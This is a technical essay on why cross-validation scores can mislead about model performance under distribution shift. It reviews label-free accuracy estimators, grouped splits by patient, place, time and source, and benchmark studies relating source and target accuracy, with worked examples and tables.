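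Whether that condition holds can depend on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, the relation of label to input hasn't changed, because a cat on grass is still a cat. Photographs with a misleading background rise from 5% to 50% of cases, so they should get a weight of 10, which would bring the estimate to the correct 50%. But to calculate that weight, the analyst has to learn from unlabelled photographs that cats on grass, specifically, have become more common. That amounts to telling cats from dogs in the target, which is the task the classifier was supposed to perform.

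### Predicting accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that no method of estimating target accuracy works for every kind of shift. Suppose an analyst knows the exact source distribution, including its labels, and the exact distribution of target inputs. The analyst can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels in the target. Estimating the accuracy is then as hard as finding the best predictor for the target.

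Covariate shift and label shift each leave only one possibility, but not the same one. The influenza test described earlier is positive for 12.5% of patients when 10% are infected. Suppose the share of positive results then rises to 35%. If this is label shift, 40% of patients are now infected and the test is 89% accurate. If it is covariate shift, a positive result still means a 64% chance of influenza, and the accuracy is

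0.35 × 64 + 0.65 × 97.7 = 85.9%

The share of positive results is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot use it to determine which accuracy is right. Garg and colleagues prove this with two overlapping bell curves.

Garg and colleagues' practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses the model's own confidence to predict its accuracy on unlabelled target cases. If the model gets 90% of held-out source cases right, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of all held-out source cases exceed. The predicted accuracy is the share of target cases above that level. In tests on image and text datasets, ATC's predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but Garg and colleagues say it must fail for some shifts. In the cat-and-dog example, ATC would predict about 89% accuracy for a model whose confidence matches its accuracy in the source (with ties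 broken at random).

Other methods try to set a lower bound on the model's accuracy in the target data. One is Rosenfeld and Garg's Dis², which Mishra and Liu (2025) improved in *ODD*. Dis² trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source cases and disagree with it as much as possible on target cases. The critic's labels stand in for the true labels least favorable to the model that the data allow. If the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of source cases and 12% of target cases, the model's error should rise by at most 10 percentage points, plus an allowance for sampling.

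Dis² pushes the critic in opposite directions wherever source and target inputs overlap, which makes it more pessimistic than necessary. ODD trains another classifier to tell the two populations apart and gives less weight to disagreement on target cases that look like source cases. It assumes that:

- one labelling rule is correct in both populations, so that λ is zero;
- where the populations overlap, the model's error is no higher in the target than in the source;
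- elsewhere, the critic is at least as unfavourable to the model as the truth is.

Mishra and Liu tested the methods on benchmark datasets. These are their results for models trained without an adversarial method for making source and target look alike:

| Method | Average distance from the true accuracy (points) | Predictions no higher than the true accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 9.9 |
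| ATC | 6.6 | 28.6 |
| Dis² | 15.3 | 98.9 |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93.4 |

ATC came closest on average but was too optimistic 71% of the time. ODD is a better guide for a cautious buyer, and more precise than Dis². If its assumptions hold, its bounds should fail at most 1% of the time, but they failed 6.6% of the time. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. For models trained to represent source and target inputs similarly, 27% of ODD's bounds failed.

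A shortcut breaks the first two assumptions. All four combinations of ears and background are common in both populations, so ODD's overlap assumption would cap the shortcut rule's target error at 5%, but the actual error is 50%. Dis² does not make that assumption, but with λ set to zero, its error bound is 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32, which implies an accuracy of at least 68% when the actual accuracy is 50%.

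Larger experiments fit this explanation. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored how well each method ranked the models, from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse. COTT, in the table below, compares a model's predicted labels in the target with the true labels in the source.

| Dataset | Change in the target | ATC | COTT | Methods above 0.7 (of ten) |
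|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial image corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Waterbirds | Background that had predicted the label | 0.22 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA | Mostly blond men | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Demographic group | 0.05 | −0.85 | 1 |

Backgrounds change in both NICO++ and Waterbirds, but Yu and colleagues think NICO++ mainly changes the inputs, not their relation to the label. On CelebA, models tend to be confident that a blond man is not blond, which makes confidence misleading for any method that relies on it.

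Each of the last three test sets is the subgroup on which models do worst, so small or unusual groups, rather than shortcuts, might explain the results. Yu and colleagues checked this by predicting performance separately for each category of another image dataset, where no strong shortcut defined the groups. In this test, five methods had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports the shortcut explanation, although the comparison uses different images and only half of the methods.

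### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Deliberately altered inputs are a target distribution that an opponent chooses after studying the model. Keevers cites image classifiers that mistook a bus for a stop sign after changes in brightness too small for people to see, and software that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign because someone had stuck white tape on it. The total variation distance can be as large as 1 even if every image changes only slightly, since none of the altered images need occur in the source. The bound then allows any error. Anyone who claims robustness against an adversary therefore has to state which alterations are allowed, such as a maximum change to each pixel, and search for the worst of them, which cross-validation on random folds does not do. Some methods train the model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the source, but Yu and colleagues note that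 they tend to be too pessimistic. An analyst who allowed every shift up to a distance of 0.45, including shifts that nobody expects, would have to plan for a 65% error from the core-feature rule.

### Which assumptions cross-validation hides

A defender of cross-validation can reply that all these methods also need assumptions, some of them untestable, and that cross-validation is at least simple. Keevers criticizes cross-validation but says it is popular partly because it "makes relatively few assumptions".

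Ordinary cross-validation makes few assumptions when the score describes the source, where i.i.d. sampling is the main requirement. It makes more when the score is used to predict performance in another setting. Ordinary cross-validation is importance-weighted cross-validation with every weight set to 1. Used this way, it assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, as the weighted version does, and also that the mix of inputs is unchanged. Neither assumption appears in the formula, so an analyst can make them without noticing.

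| Method | What it needs from the target | What it assumes about the target | Accuracy of the shortcut rule (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | Nothing | Same inputs and same relation to the label | 95% |
| Weighted cross-validation | Weights, or unlabelled cases to estimate them | Overlapping inputs and same relation to the label | 91% |
| Dis², in large samples | Unlabelled cases | One correct labelling rule, and a critic at least as bad as the truth | At least 68% |
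| Ben-David and colleagues' bound, in large samples | Unlabelled cases and λ | Nothing further | At least 28% |
| Scoring a labelled target sample | Labelled cases | Later cases resemble the sample | About 50% |

A stated assumption can still be false. The weighted estimate of 91% is hardly better than 95%, and a reader might trust it more because the analyst appears to have dealt with the shift. If nothing has changed, estimated weights only add noise. But stating an assumption lets others check it. Unlabelled target cases can show whether the inputs have changed, and an expert can judge whether the same symptoms still mean the same disease.

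Checking how labels relate to inputs in the target requires labelled target data. Garg and colleagues call collecting such labels prohibitively expensive, especially when the target keeps changing. That is true for measuring accuracy precisely, since estimating an accuracy near 90% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 400 labelled cases. Detecting a large drop in accuracy takes far fewer. With 20 labelled target photographs, the shortcut rule would typically get about ten right, whereas a model with 91% accuracy would get ten or fewer right less than once in 100,000 tries.

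## Experiments that change only the split: by person, place, time or source

A developer without labelled data from the target can still learn something about how a model handles change if the source data come from several people, places, periods or institutions. The developer keeps the data and the learning algorithm the same and changes only the rule for forming folds. For example, random folds can put one patient's records in both training and test data, while grouped folds keep them together. If the score is lower with grouped folds, the difference estimates how much the random folds overstated performance on new patients.

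There are two possible causes, and they have different consequences. Suppose a model that detects a disease from wearable sensors gets these scores:

| What each fold holds out | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random records | 95 |
| Whole patients, with all clinics still in the training data | 85 |
| Whole clinics | 78 |

The first fall, of ten points, occurs because related cases no longer appear in both the training and test sets. Those cases made the 95% too high an estimate for new patients, even at the same clinics under the same conditions. The second fall, of seven points, occurs because other clinics have different patients or equipment. The 85% is still a fair estimate for new patients at the original clinics. Holding out larger groups can also lower accuracy by leaving less data for training, so a careful comparison keeps the training sets the same size.

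### By person

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the first cause with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten identical records.

If the analyst splits the 40 records randomly into ten folds, every test record has copies in the training data, so a rule that assigns each test record the diagnosis of the closest training record is always right. If the analyst holds out one person at a time, the same rule gets all four people wrong, because each person's closest neighbour has the opposite diagnosis. (Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50%, which a less naive rule might reach.) With random folds, the rule only needs to match records from the same person, which is much easier than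 recognising the disease.

Saeb and colleagues then tried both splits on real data. Thirty people had carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing up and down stairs. The phone's motion sensors supplied 10,299 records, each covering 2.56 seconds. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had to name the activity. These were its approximate error rates:

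| People and folds | Random records (%) | Whole people held out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 folds | 2 | 27 |
| 30 people, 2 folds | 2 | 9 |
| 30 people, 30 folds | 2 | 7 |

A model could not work out the activity by recognising the person, because everybody performed all six activities. The advantage must have come from having seen how that person walks or climbs stairs. The 27% also reflects a shortage of data, since each of those models was trained on only one person. With 30 people the gap was much smaller, but the error was still more than three times as high for a new person.

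To find out which split was closer to the truth, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients. Each of ten features was the sum of

- a disease effect, +0.5 for patients and −0.5 for healthy people;
- a shift peculiar to the person, with standard deviation b;
- noise that differed from record to record, with standard deviation c;
- a small constant shared by everybody.

Consider b = 2 and c = 0. All of a person's records are then identical, so a model tested on random records can look up nearly every answer. For new people, even the best possible rule has an error rate of

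Φ(−0.5 × √10 / 2) = Φ(−0.79) = 21%

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The record-wise score (from random records) would therefore be close to perfect for a diagnosis that is wrong for one new patient in five.

Saeb and colleagues tested every trained forest on ten more simulated people. The subject-wise error, estimated by holding out whole people, was close to the error on these new people, but the record-wise error was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to recognise.

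They also reviewed 62 published papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors. Of these, 28 (45%) had split by record. Among the 47 papers that gave a usable figure, the median reported error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13.0% for subject-wise splits. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the papers studied different diseases with different data. Record-wise splitting has continued in some fields. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* describes two studies that pooled all participants' days of data before dividing them at random, and a third that did not report whether it had kept each participant's data on one side of the split.

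### The dispute over holding out whole people

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) continues the argument between the paper's authors and two of its reviewers. Little objected that records can cluster by person and still be independent of one another. In that case, he argued, random folds are valid, and holding out a whole person creates a mismatch between the training and test data. In his example, which used speech recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, one feature had a different distribution in every person, yet successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06.

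The disagreement depends on what counts as a new case. Little's model fits future recordings from people already in the study. A diagnostic test will be used on other people, and the mismatch he describes will occur with every new patient. The low correlation doesn't resolve the disagreement either. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, the noise is independent from record to record, so successive records from one person are uncorrelated around that person's own average. But all of a person's records share the same shift, so among people with the same diagnosis, two records from one person have a correlation of b²/(b² + c²), which is 0.5 when b and c are equal.

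Little also suggested that subject-wise models may do worse because holding out a person removes part of the pattern from the training data, so the models underfit. This can happen in a small study, and the 27% error is probably an extreme case. Underfitting cannot explain the simulation, where the record-wise forests trained on records from all or most of the people and still did much worse on new people than their scores had indicated.

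His objection about other confounds is harder to answer. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease. Holding out whole people would not reveal this, and readers might trust the result more because the researchers had used the recommended split. Varoquaux agreed that changing the split can measure the effect of a confound but cannot remove it. He described a study that predicted age from brain scans. Because older people move more in the scanner, the researchers checked their model on a subset chosen to make age and movement uncorrelated.

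Little advised running both splits and investigating any unexpected difference. He also warned that holding out one person at a time gives widely varying scores because people differ. This variation makes the average harder to estimate, but it is useful to a doctor who wants to know how badly the model might do on the next patient.

The difference between splits can be small. On one dataset for predicting clicks on advertisements, Roth found that scattering each advertisement's records across random folds raised the AUC by only 0.01 compared with grouped folds.

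### A review of gait studies

A larger gap appears in *Predictive accuracy of machine learning and markerless gait analysis for return-to-sport* (Satija and Dkhar, 2026), a review of 11 studies of people with leg injuries. It reports accuracies of 66 to 73% when researchers held out one person at a time and 91% with standard k-fold cross-validation. The review attributes the difference to trials from the same person appearing in both training and test data.

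That explanation is plausible, but the 66% and 73% match the accuracies that the review lists for two separate studies, one of 25 soccer players and one of 12 rugby players. The people, sensors and tasks therefore differed as well as the splits, so these figures do not show how much the splits contributed.

The review also describes one external test. When Richter and colleagues applied an existing algorithm to a new group of people, its AUC fell from 0.94 to between 0.53 and 0.62, which is little better than chance. The title of their paper mentions predicting future injury as well as judging the state of rehabilitation. If the low figures come from the first task and the 0.94 from the second, part of the fall reflects a harder question. (Elsewhere, the review states that none of its 11 studies had external validation, which is difficult to reconcile with this account.)

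### By place

Neighbouring plots of land resemble each other, much as records from one person do. *Unlocking Roadside Carbon Sequestration Potential* uses satellite images to estimate the biomass of vegetation beside highways, and splits its data at random. The paper acknowledges that its accuracy may be too optimistic because nearby plots share environmental conditions and management. It recommends spatial cross-validation, which divides the region into blocks and holds out whole blocks.

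Ecologists have found that splitting data by place can change the conclusion about a model, as Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) report in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Errors in ecological maps can also spread from one map to another. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that researchers often use published maps as inputs for further maps.

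But Wadoux and colleagues (2021) objected that spatial cross-validation can underestimate a map's accuracy. Whether it does depends on where the sampled plots lie. Suppose a biomass model has an average error of 10 tonnes per hectare within 5 km of a training plot and 30 tonnes per hectare farther away. Suppose also that the blocks are large enough to put every held-out plot more than 5 km from the training data.

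| | Plots in clusters | Plots spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out plots within 5 km of a training plot, random folds (%) | 95 | 95 |
| Mapped region within 5 km of a plot (%) | 40 | 95 |
| Error estimated with random folds | 11 | 11 |
| Error estimated with spatial blocks | 30 | 30 |
| True average error of the map | 22 | 11 |

Random folds give the right answer for evenly spread plots but half the true error for clustered ones. The blocks overestimate the error in both cases, because they test the model only on distant places and much of the map is close to a plot. An analyst who knows the distances can combine the two results, as importance-weighted cross-validation would:

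0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22

Splitting by distance works only if prediction gets harder with distance. A plot 50 km from the training plots in the same type of forest may be easier to predict than one 10 km away on a mountain.

Besides scoring its models by spatial cross-validation, *Crowdsourced biodiversity monitoring fills gaps in global plant trait mapping* used the model from each fold to predict every pixel of the map, then divided the standard deviation of these predictions by their mean. The result measures stability, since it shows where the prediction depends on which blocks were in the training data, although the paper presents it as a further assessment of robustness. In a region without any plots, the models could all make similar predictions that are wrong.

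### By time

For time-ordered data, the usual alternative to random folds is walk-forward evaluation. The analyst trains on the earliest block and tests on the next, then adds that block to the training data and tests on the one after it, so each model is trained only on data from before its test period.

The early models in walk-forward validation have little training data, which can lower the scores for a reason unrelated to time. Roth's experiment therefore included a control with the same block sizes but shuffled cases. The difference between the control score and the walk-forward score shows the effect of order alone.

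| Datasets | Number | Average gain in AUC from ignoring the order | Datasets with a gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | +0.023 | 57 |
| Time columns that turned out to be spurious | 23 | +0.002 | Not reported |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 | 42 |

Roth concludes that random folds are adequate for typical benchmarks without temporal structure but too optimistic where the data drift. The near-zero average for the spurious columns supports the first claim. The currency prices are weaker evidence for the second, because if they are unpredictable, as Roth assumes, a model should score near chance in any order, and random folds would have little performance to exaggerate.

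The +0.023 average is also fragile. Only eight of the 14 datasets showed a gain, and a fair coin would give eight or more heads in 14 tosses about 40% of the time. The largest gain, 0.12, came from a sample of 20,000 credit card transactions used for detecting fraud, but on the full 284,000 transactions the gain was only 0.013. If the average includes the 0.12, using 0.013 instead would lower it to about 0.015. The other gains Roth lists, for electricity prices, a drug directory and road safety, were 0.02 to 0.03.

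In time-ordered data, a gap in scores between splits can come from overlap between training and test cases or from change over time, and analysts can partly separate the two. In finance, a label may record whether a price rises over the next two days, so the labels for Monday and Tuesday overlap. Analysts can remove the training cases whose labels overlap the test period, along with those just after it. If the model then scores higher when trained on both earlier and later data than on earlier data alone, the difference suggests that the market changed, provided that the training sets are the same size.

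In their review, Satija and Dkhar describe a case in which the change was real. A neural network used sensor data to tell people with a reconstructed left knee from people with a reconstructed right knee. On data collected three to six months after surgery, its AUC was 0.95 for walking and 0.96 for jogging. On data from a second visit at nine months, its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.55, about what guessing would give. Satija and Dkhar attribute the drop to people's movements returning to normal as they recover. The exact figures are unreliable because only eight people contributed to the second visit, but no random split of the first visit's data could have revealed the problem.

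### Leaving out whole sources

Medical researchers call leave-one-source-out "internal–external cross-validation". It is internal because all the sources belong to one dataset, and external because each model is tested on a source left out of its training data. The source may be a hospital, one of several schizophrenia trials or one of several collections of malicious prompts. The procedure is the same as in ordinary k-fold cross-validation, except that the analyst should report each source's score as well as the average.

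TRIPOD-Cluster is a 19-item checklist for reporting prediction models built or tested on data from several sources. In the accompanying guide, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) describe a random split as a weak form of internal validation, because it leaves too little data for training and testing in a small dataset and creates two parts that differ only by chance in a large one. They think a split by hospital may be useful in large datasets, but consider internal–external cross-validation more informative because it shows how performance varies.

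Variation can be expected because patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other and receive similar care. Hospitals can also differ in their patients, in how common the outcome is and in how strongly each feature predicts it. One of the guide's examples is IMPACT, a database of 11,022 people with head injuries from 15 studies. Some of its trials had lower mortality, possibly because they had excluded the most severe injuries. A model trained on those trials alone could underestimate the risk elsewhere.

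When folds are split by source rather than at random, the fold standard deviation gives some information about how performance changes between settings, because it includes real differences between sources as well as chance. Those differences remain however many patients each source has.

### The sample size is the number of sources

Each source supplies only one example of a setting, so a dataset with many patients can still cover very few settings. Debray and colleagues list a British database with 11.3 million patients from 674 general practices, and MIMIC-III, which has 38,597 patients from only five critical care units, all in one Boston hospital.

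Suppose leave-one-source-out gives AUCs of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.89. The mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.123. If the scores are normally distributed and the next source is exchangeable with these five, meaning that it could equally well have been any one of them, a 95% prediction interval for its score is

0.84 ± 2.776 × 0.123 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.84 ± 0.38

The multiplier is again 2.776 because there are only five scores, and the 1/5 allows for uncertainty in the mean. The interval runs from 0.46, which is worse than chance, to 1.22, though the score cannot exceed 1. A confidence interval for the mean would run from 0.69 to 0.99, but a hospital that plans to use the model will get one score from the wider range, not the average.

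An interval that extends past 1 shows that the normal distribution fits badly. Assuming only that the sources are exchangeable, we can say more roughly that the sixth is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of six, so it has a one in six chance of scoring below 0.62.

The result also depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a bad source. The other four scores alone would give a prediction interval from 0.85 to 0.94, so an analyst who had only those four would have had no reason to expect a score as low as 0.62.

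Even a perfect record in five sources is limited evidence. Suppose the model meets the required standard in all five. A failure rate p is compatible with this, at the 5% level, as long as five successes in a row have at least a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.45

The model could still fail in up to 45% of similar sources. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% would take 29 successes in 29 sources, and ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 in 59. Adding patients from the same five hospitals would make each of the five scores more precise but would not change this calculation.

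Real sources may not be exchangeable either. Seo, Debray and colleagues (2022), in *Combining individual patient data from randomized and non-randomized studies*, used data on 5,650 people with rheumatoid arthritis from three clinical trials and two patient registries. Trials select patients by strict criteria, while registries follow patients in ordinary care. Someone predicting performance in a third registry would therefore have only two closely comparable sources. To account for this, some of the proposed models estimate treatment effects from all the studies, but estimate the baseline level of disease and the effects of patient characteristics from a single registry that represents the target population.

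### Splitting as the model will be used

These experiments support the rule that a model's intended use should determine the split. Saeb and colleagues express this rule in their title, and Varoquaux states it directly.

| Planned use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Following people already in the data | Their later records |
| Diagnosing new people at the same hospitals | Whole people |
| Mapping places between and beyond the sampled plots | Places at similar distances from the training plots |
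| Making forecasts for next year | Later periods |
| Moving to a new hospital | Whole hospitals |

The first row is an exception to the advice to keep all of a person's records on the same side of the split. If a model will follow patients whose earlier records are available for training, removing those records from the training data would make the test harder than the real task. Splitting the records at random would still be wrong, as Saeb and colleagues point out, because the model could learn a patient's present condition from future records.

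Some models will face several changes at once. To estimate how well a model will work at a new hospital next year, the analyst should train it on earlier data from some hospitals and test it on later data from another. This leaves fewer cases for both training and testing, and if the score falls, the analyst needs further splits to find out whether the change of hospital or the change of year was responsible.

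Little opposed making any such rule mandatory, and his example of the younger volunteers shows the limit of such a rule. If every clinic recruited healthy volunteers who were younger than its patients, a model that detected age would do well on each held-out clinic.

The same applies to any condition that is absent from all the sources. Suppose the pet photographs came from five collections, and the background pointed to the right animal in 95% of the pictures in each. Leaving out one collection at a time would give the shortcut rule five scores near 95% and a narrow prediction interval for a sixth. That interval would be valid for another collection of the same kind, but the rule would be right only half the time on photographs in which the background is uninformative.

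## Benchmark experiments: whether source scores predict scores elsewhere

Many developers have only one source and no labelled target data, so they can only hope that a model with a good source score will also do well elsewhere. Benchmark researchers have tested whether it does by training many models on one dataset and scoring each on held-out source data and on data from another source.

Most of these studies use a single held-out test set from the source instead of k folds. The inference is the same, because a random test set and random folds both sample the source distribution. The test sets are also large. With 10,000 images, an accuracy of 93% has a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point, so cross-validation would add little precision.

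### Rebuilding two test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original image sources, and copied the original labelling instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was lower on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

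They also checked whether cross-validation would have predicted the fall. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five folds of 10,000 and retrained three models for each fold.

| Model | Mean and standard deviation over five folds (%) | New test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.8 ± 0.2 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 96.3 ± 0.2 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake | 97.3 ± 0.1 | 93.0 |

Cross-validation put the three models in the right order but gave no warning of the fall. A similar test on ImageNet gave a model called ResNet-50 a score of about 92.6% in every fold and 84.7% on the new photographs. (These are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.)

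The ranking of the full set of models also changed little. On the new ImageNet photographs, the model that had ranked first came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, but both scored 72.2%.

The newest models generally lost the least accuracy. If the fall had come from years of tuning that fitted models to the old test images, they should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

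They think it more likely that small differences in how people selected the images made the new sets harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, which differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that a photograph showed its class.

| Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 |
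| 0.85 | −3.2 |
| 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original images had an average share of 0.71, so the first version matches them most closely. Accuracy varied by about 14 points between versions, although all the photographs came from the same website and had correct labels.

The shift between the old and new CIFAR-10 images would have been hard to notice. Recht and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two sets apart, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. The classifiers had only 3,200 training images, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference. Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest images from both sets did slightly better on the new ones.

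### Fitting the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and many other shifts. For each shift, they plotted every model's target accuracy against its source accuracy and fitted a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹, the probit, is the inverse of the Φ used earlier. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. Without it, the line Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 would predict a target accuracy below zero for a model with 40% source accuracy.

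Two models are enough to fix a line. On the original and new CIFAR-10 test sets, VGG scored 93.0% and 84.9%, and the best model scored 98.4% and 95.5%. In probits, VGG goes from 1.476 to 1.032 and the best model from 2.144 to 1.695, so

a = (1.695 − 1.032) / (2.144 − 1.476) = 0.99

b = 1.032 − 0.99 × 1.476 = −0.43

This line predicts the new scores of five other models from their old ones:

| Model | Original test set (%) | Predicted (%) | New test set (%) |
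|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | 97.1 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.8 | 85.2 |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.3 | 73.1 |

Every prediction is within 0.6 points, although 2,000 images give a margin of error of one to two points.

If a relation like this holds and slopes upwards, a developer can use source scores to rank models for the target without any target data. Predicting a model's accuracy on the target also requires a and b, which the developer estimates by scoring at least two models on labelled target data. A developer who needs 85% on the new images would need a model that scores about 93% on the old ones, but could not have worked out that figure from the old images alone.

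Miller and colleagues found close fits for many shifts. R² is the share of the variation in target scores that the line explains.

| Change from source to target | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNet to its rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to similar classes in another image collection | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.88 |
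| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 with random noise added | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, its amount of training data or its training time moved it along the line but rarely off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line, as it did for the wildlife photographs.

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which models are tested on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

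Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. If the classifier labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole test set is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on any test set, so plotting classifiers' probits on one test set against their probits on another gives a straight line. For CIFAR-10, the slope a near 1 would mean that difficulty varies about as much among the new images as among the old ones, and the negative intercept b would mean that the new images are harder on average. Recht and colleagues present this only as an illustration. It assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, which may not be true if the classifiers rely on different features.

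### Equal source scores, different target scores

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models with equally strong held-out scores on the source data. To find out how much such models differ, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on far more images, varying both the seed and how the final training stage began.

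They then tested the copies on strongly corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The figures are mean accuracies and standard deviations across copies.

| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
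| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread in scores between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary images. Scores on ordinary images also did not predict which copies would do best on corrupted images, as none of the correlations between the two sets of scores was statistically distinguishable from zero. The rank correlation between scores on ordinary images and scores on ObjectNet was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, and only BiT's was clearly above zero.

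These results are compatible with the near-perfect lines, because the models that Miller and colleagues compared often differed by tens of points, while these copies differed by a few tenths of a point. BiT was about ten points better than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and stayed ahead on every stress test. Source scores can therefore predict large differences between models well but small differences poorly. Cross-validation is often used to choose between models with nearly tied scores, and source scores are least reliable for that choice.

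D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The AUC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a test that allowed for the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) gave a p-value of 0.007. A similar experiment with skin conditions was less conclusive, because only one of the four skin types showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03).

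In the cat-and-dog example, every well-trained model relies on the shortcut. With an underspecified procedure, some of the models that score equally well on the source may also work well in the target, but identifying them takes a stress test because their source scores don't distinguish them. Ten-fold cross-validation already produces ten models, and scoring all of them on images from a new camera would give some idea of how much they differ.

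The same problem affects claims that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of medical-imaging classification papers had more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming superiority. It also accounts for variation between random seeds, which raises the evidence needed to claim superiority. The paper describes this work as preliminary.

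### When a higher source score means a lower target score

The relation can also slope downwards. Suppose a classifier in the cat-and-dog example follows the background in a share w of the cases where the two features disagree, and the ears in the rest. Its accuracy is

source: 80 + 15w

target: 80 − 30w

The target score falls two points for every point the source score rises. The classifiers' scores lie on a perfectly straight line, but choosing the classifier with the highest source score means choosing the worst one for the target.

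Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, also report such reversals in several real datasets. They point out that researchers who study performance under shift often use source scores to choose which models to keep. Where the relation is reversed, those researchers will discard the models that perform best under shift and may never notice the reversal.

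Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. For linear classifiers, they also prove a lower bound on the target error under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. These results do not establish how common such reversals are.

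### Whether the benchmarks were too easy

The early evidence for a linear relationship between source and target accuracy came largely from models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues' 2025 comparison of methods for predicting target performance, covers a wider range of datasets. The methods worked well on artificially corrupted images, which earlier papers had used most often, but much less reliably on natural shifts. Many earlier papers had also compared only models with the same architecture, which gave correlations above 0.95, whereas a developer choosing a model usually has several architectures to compare.

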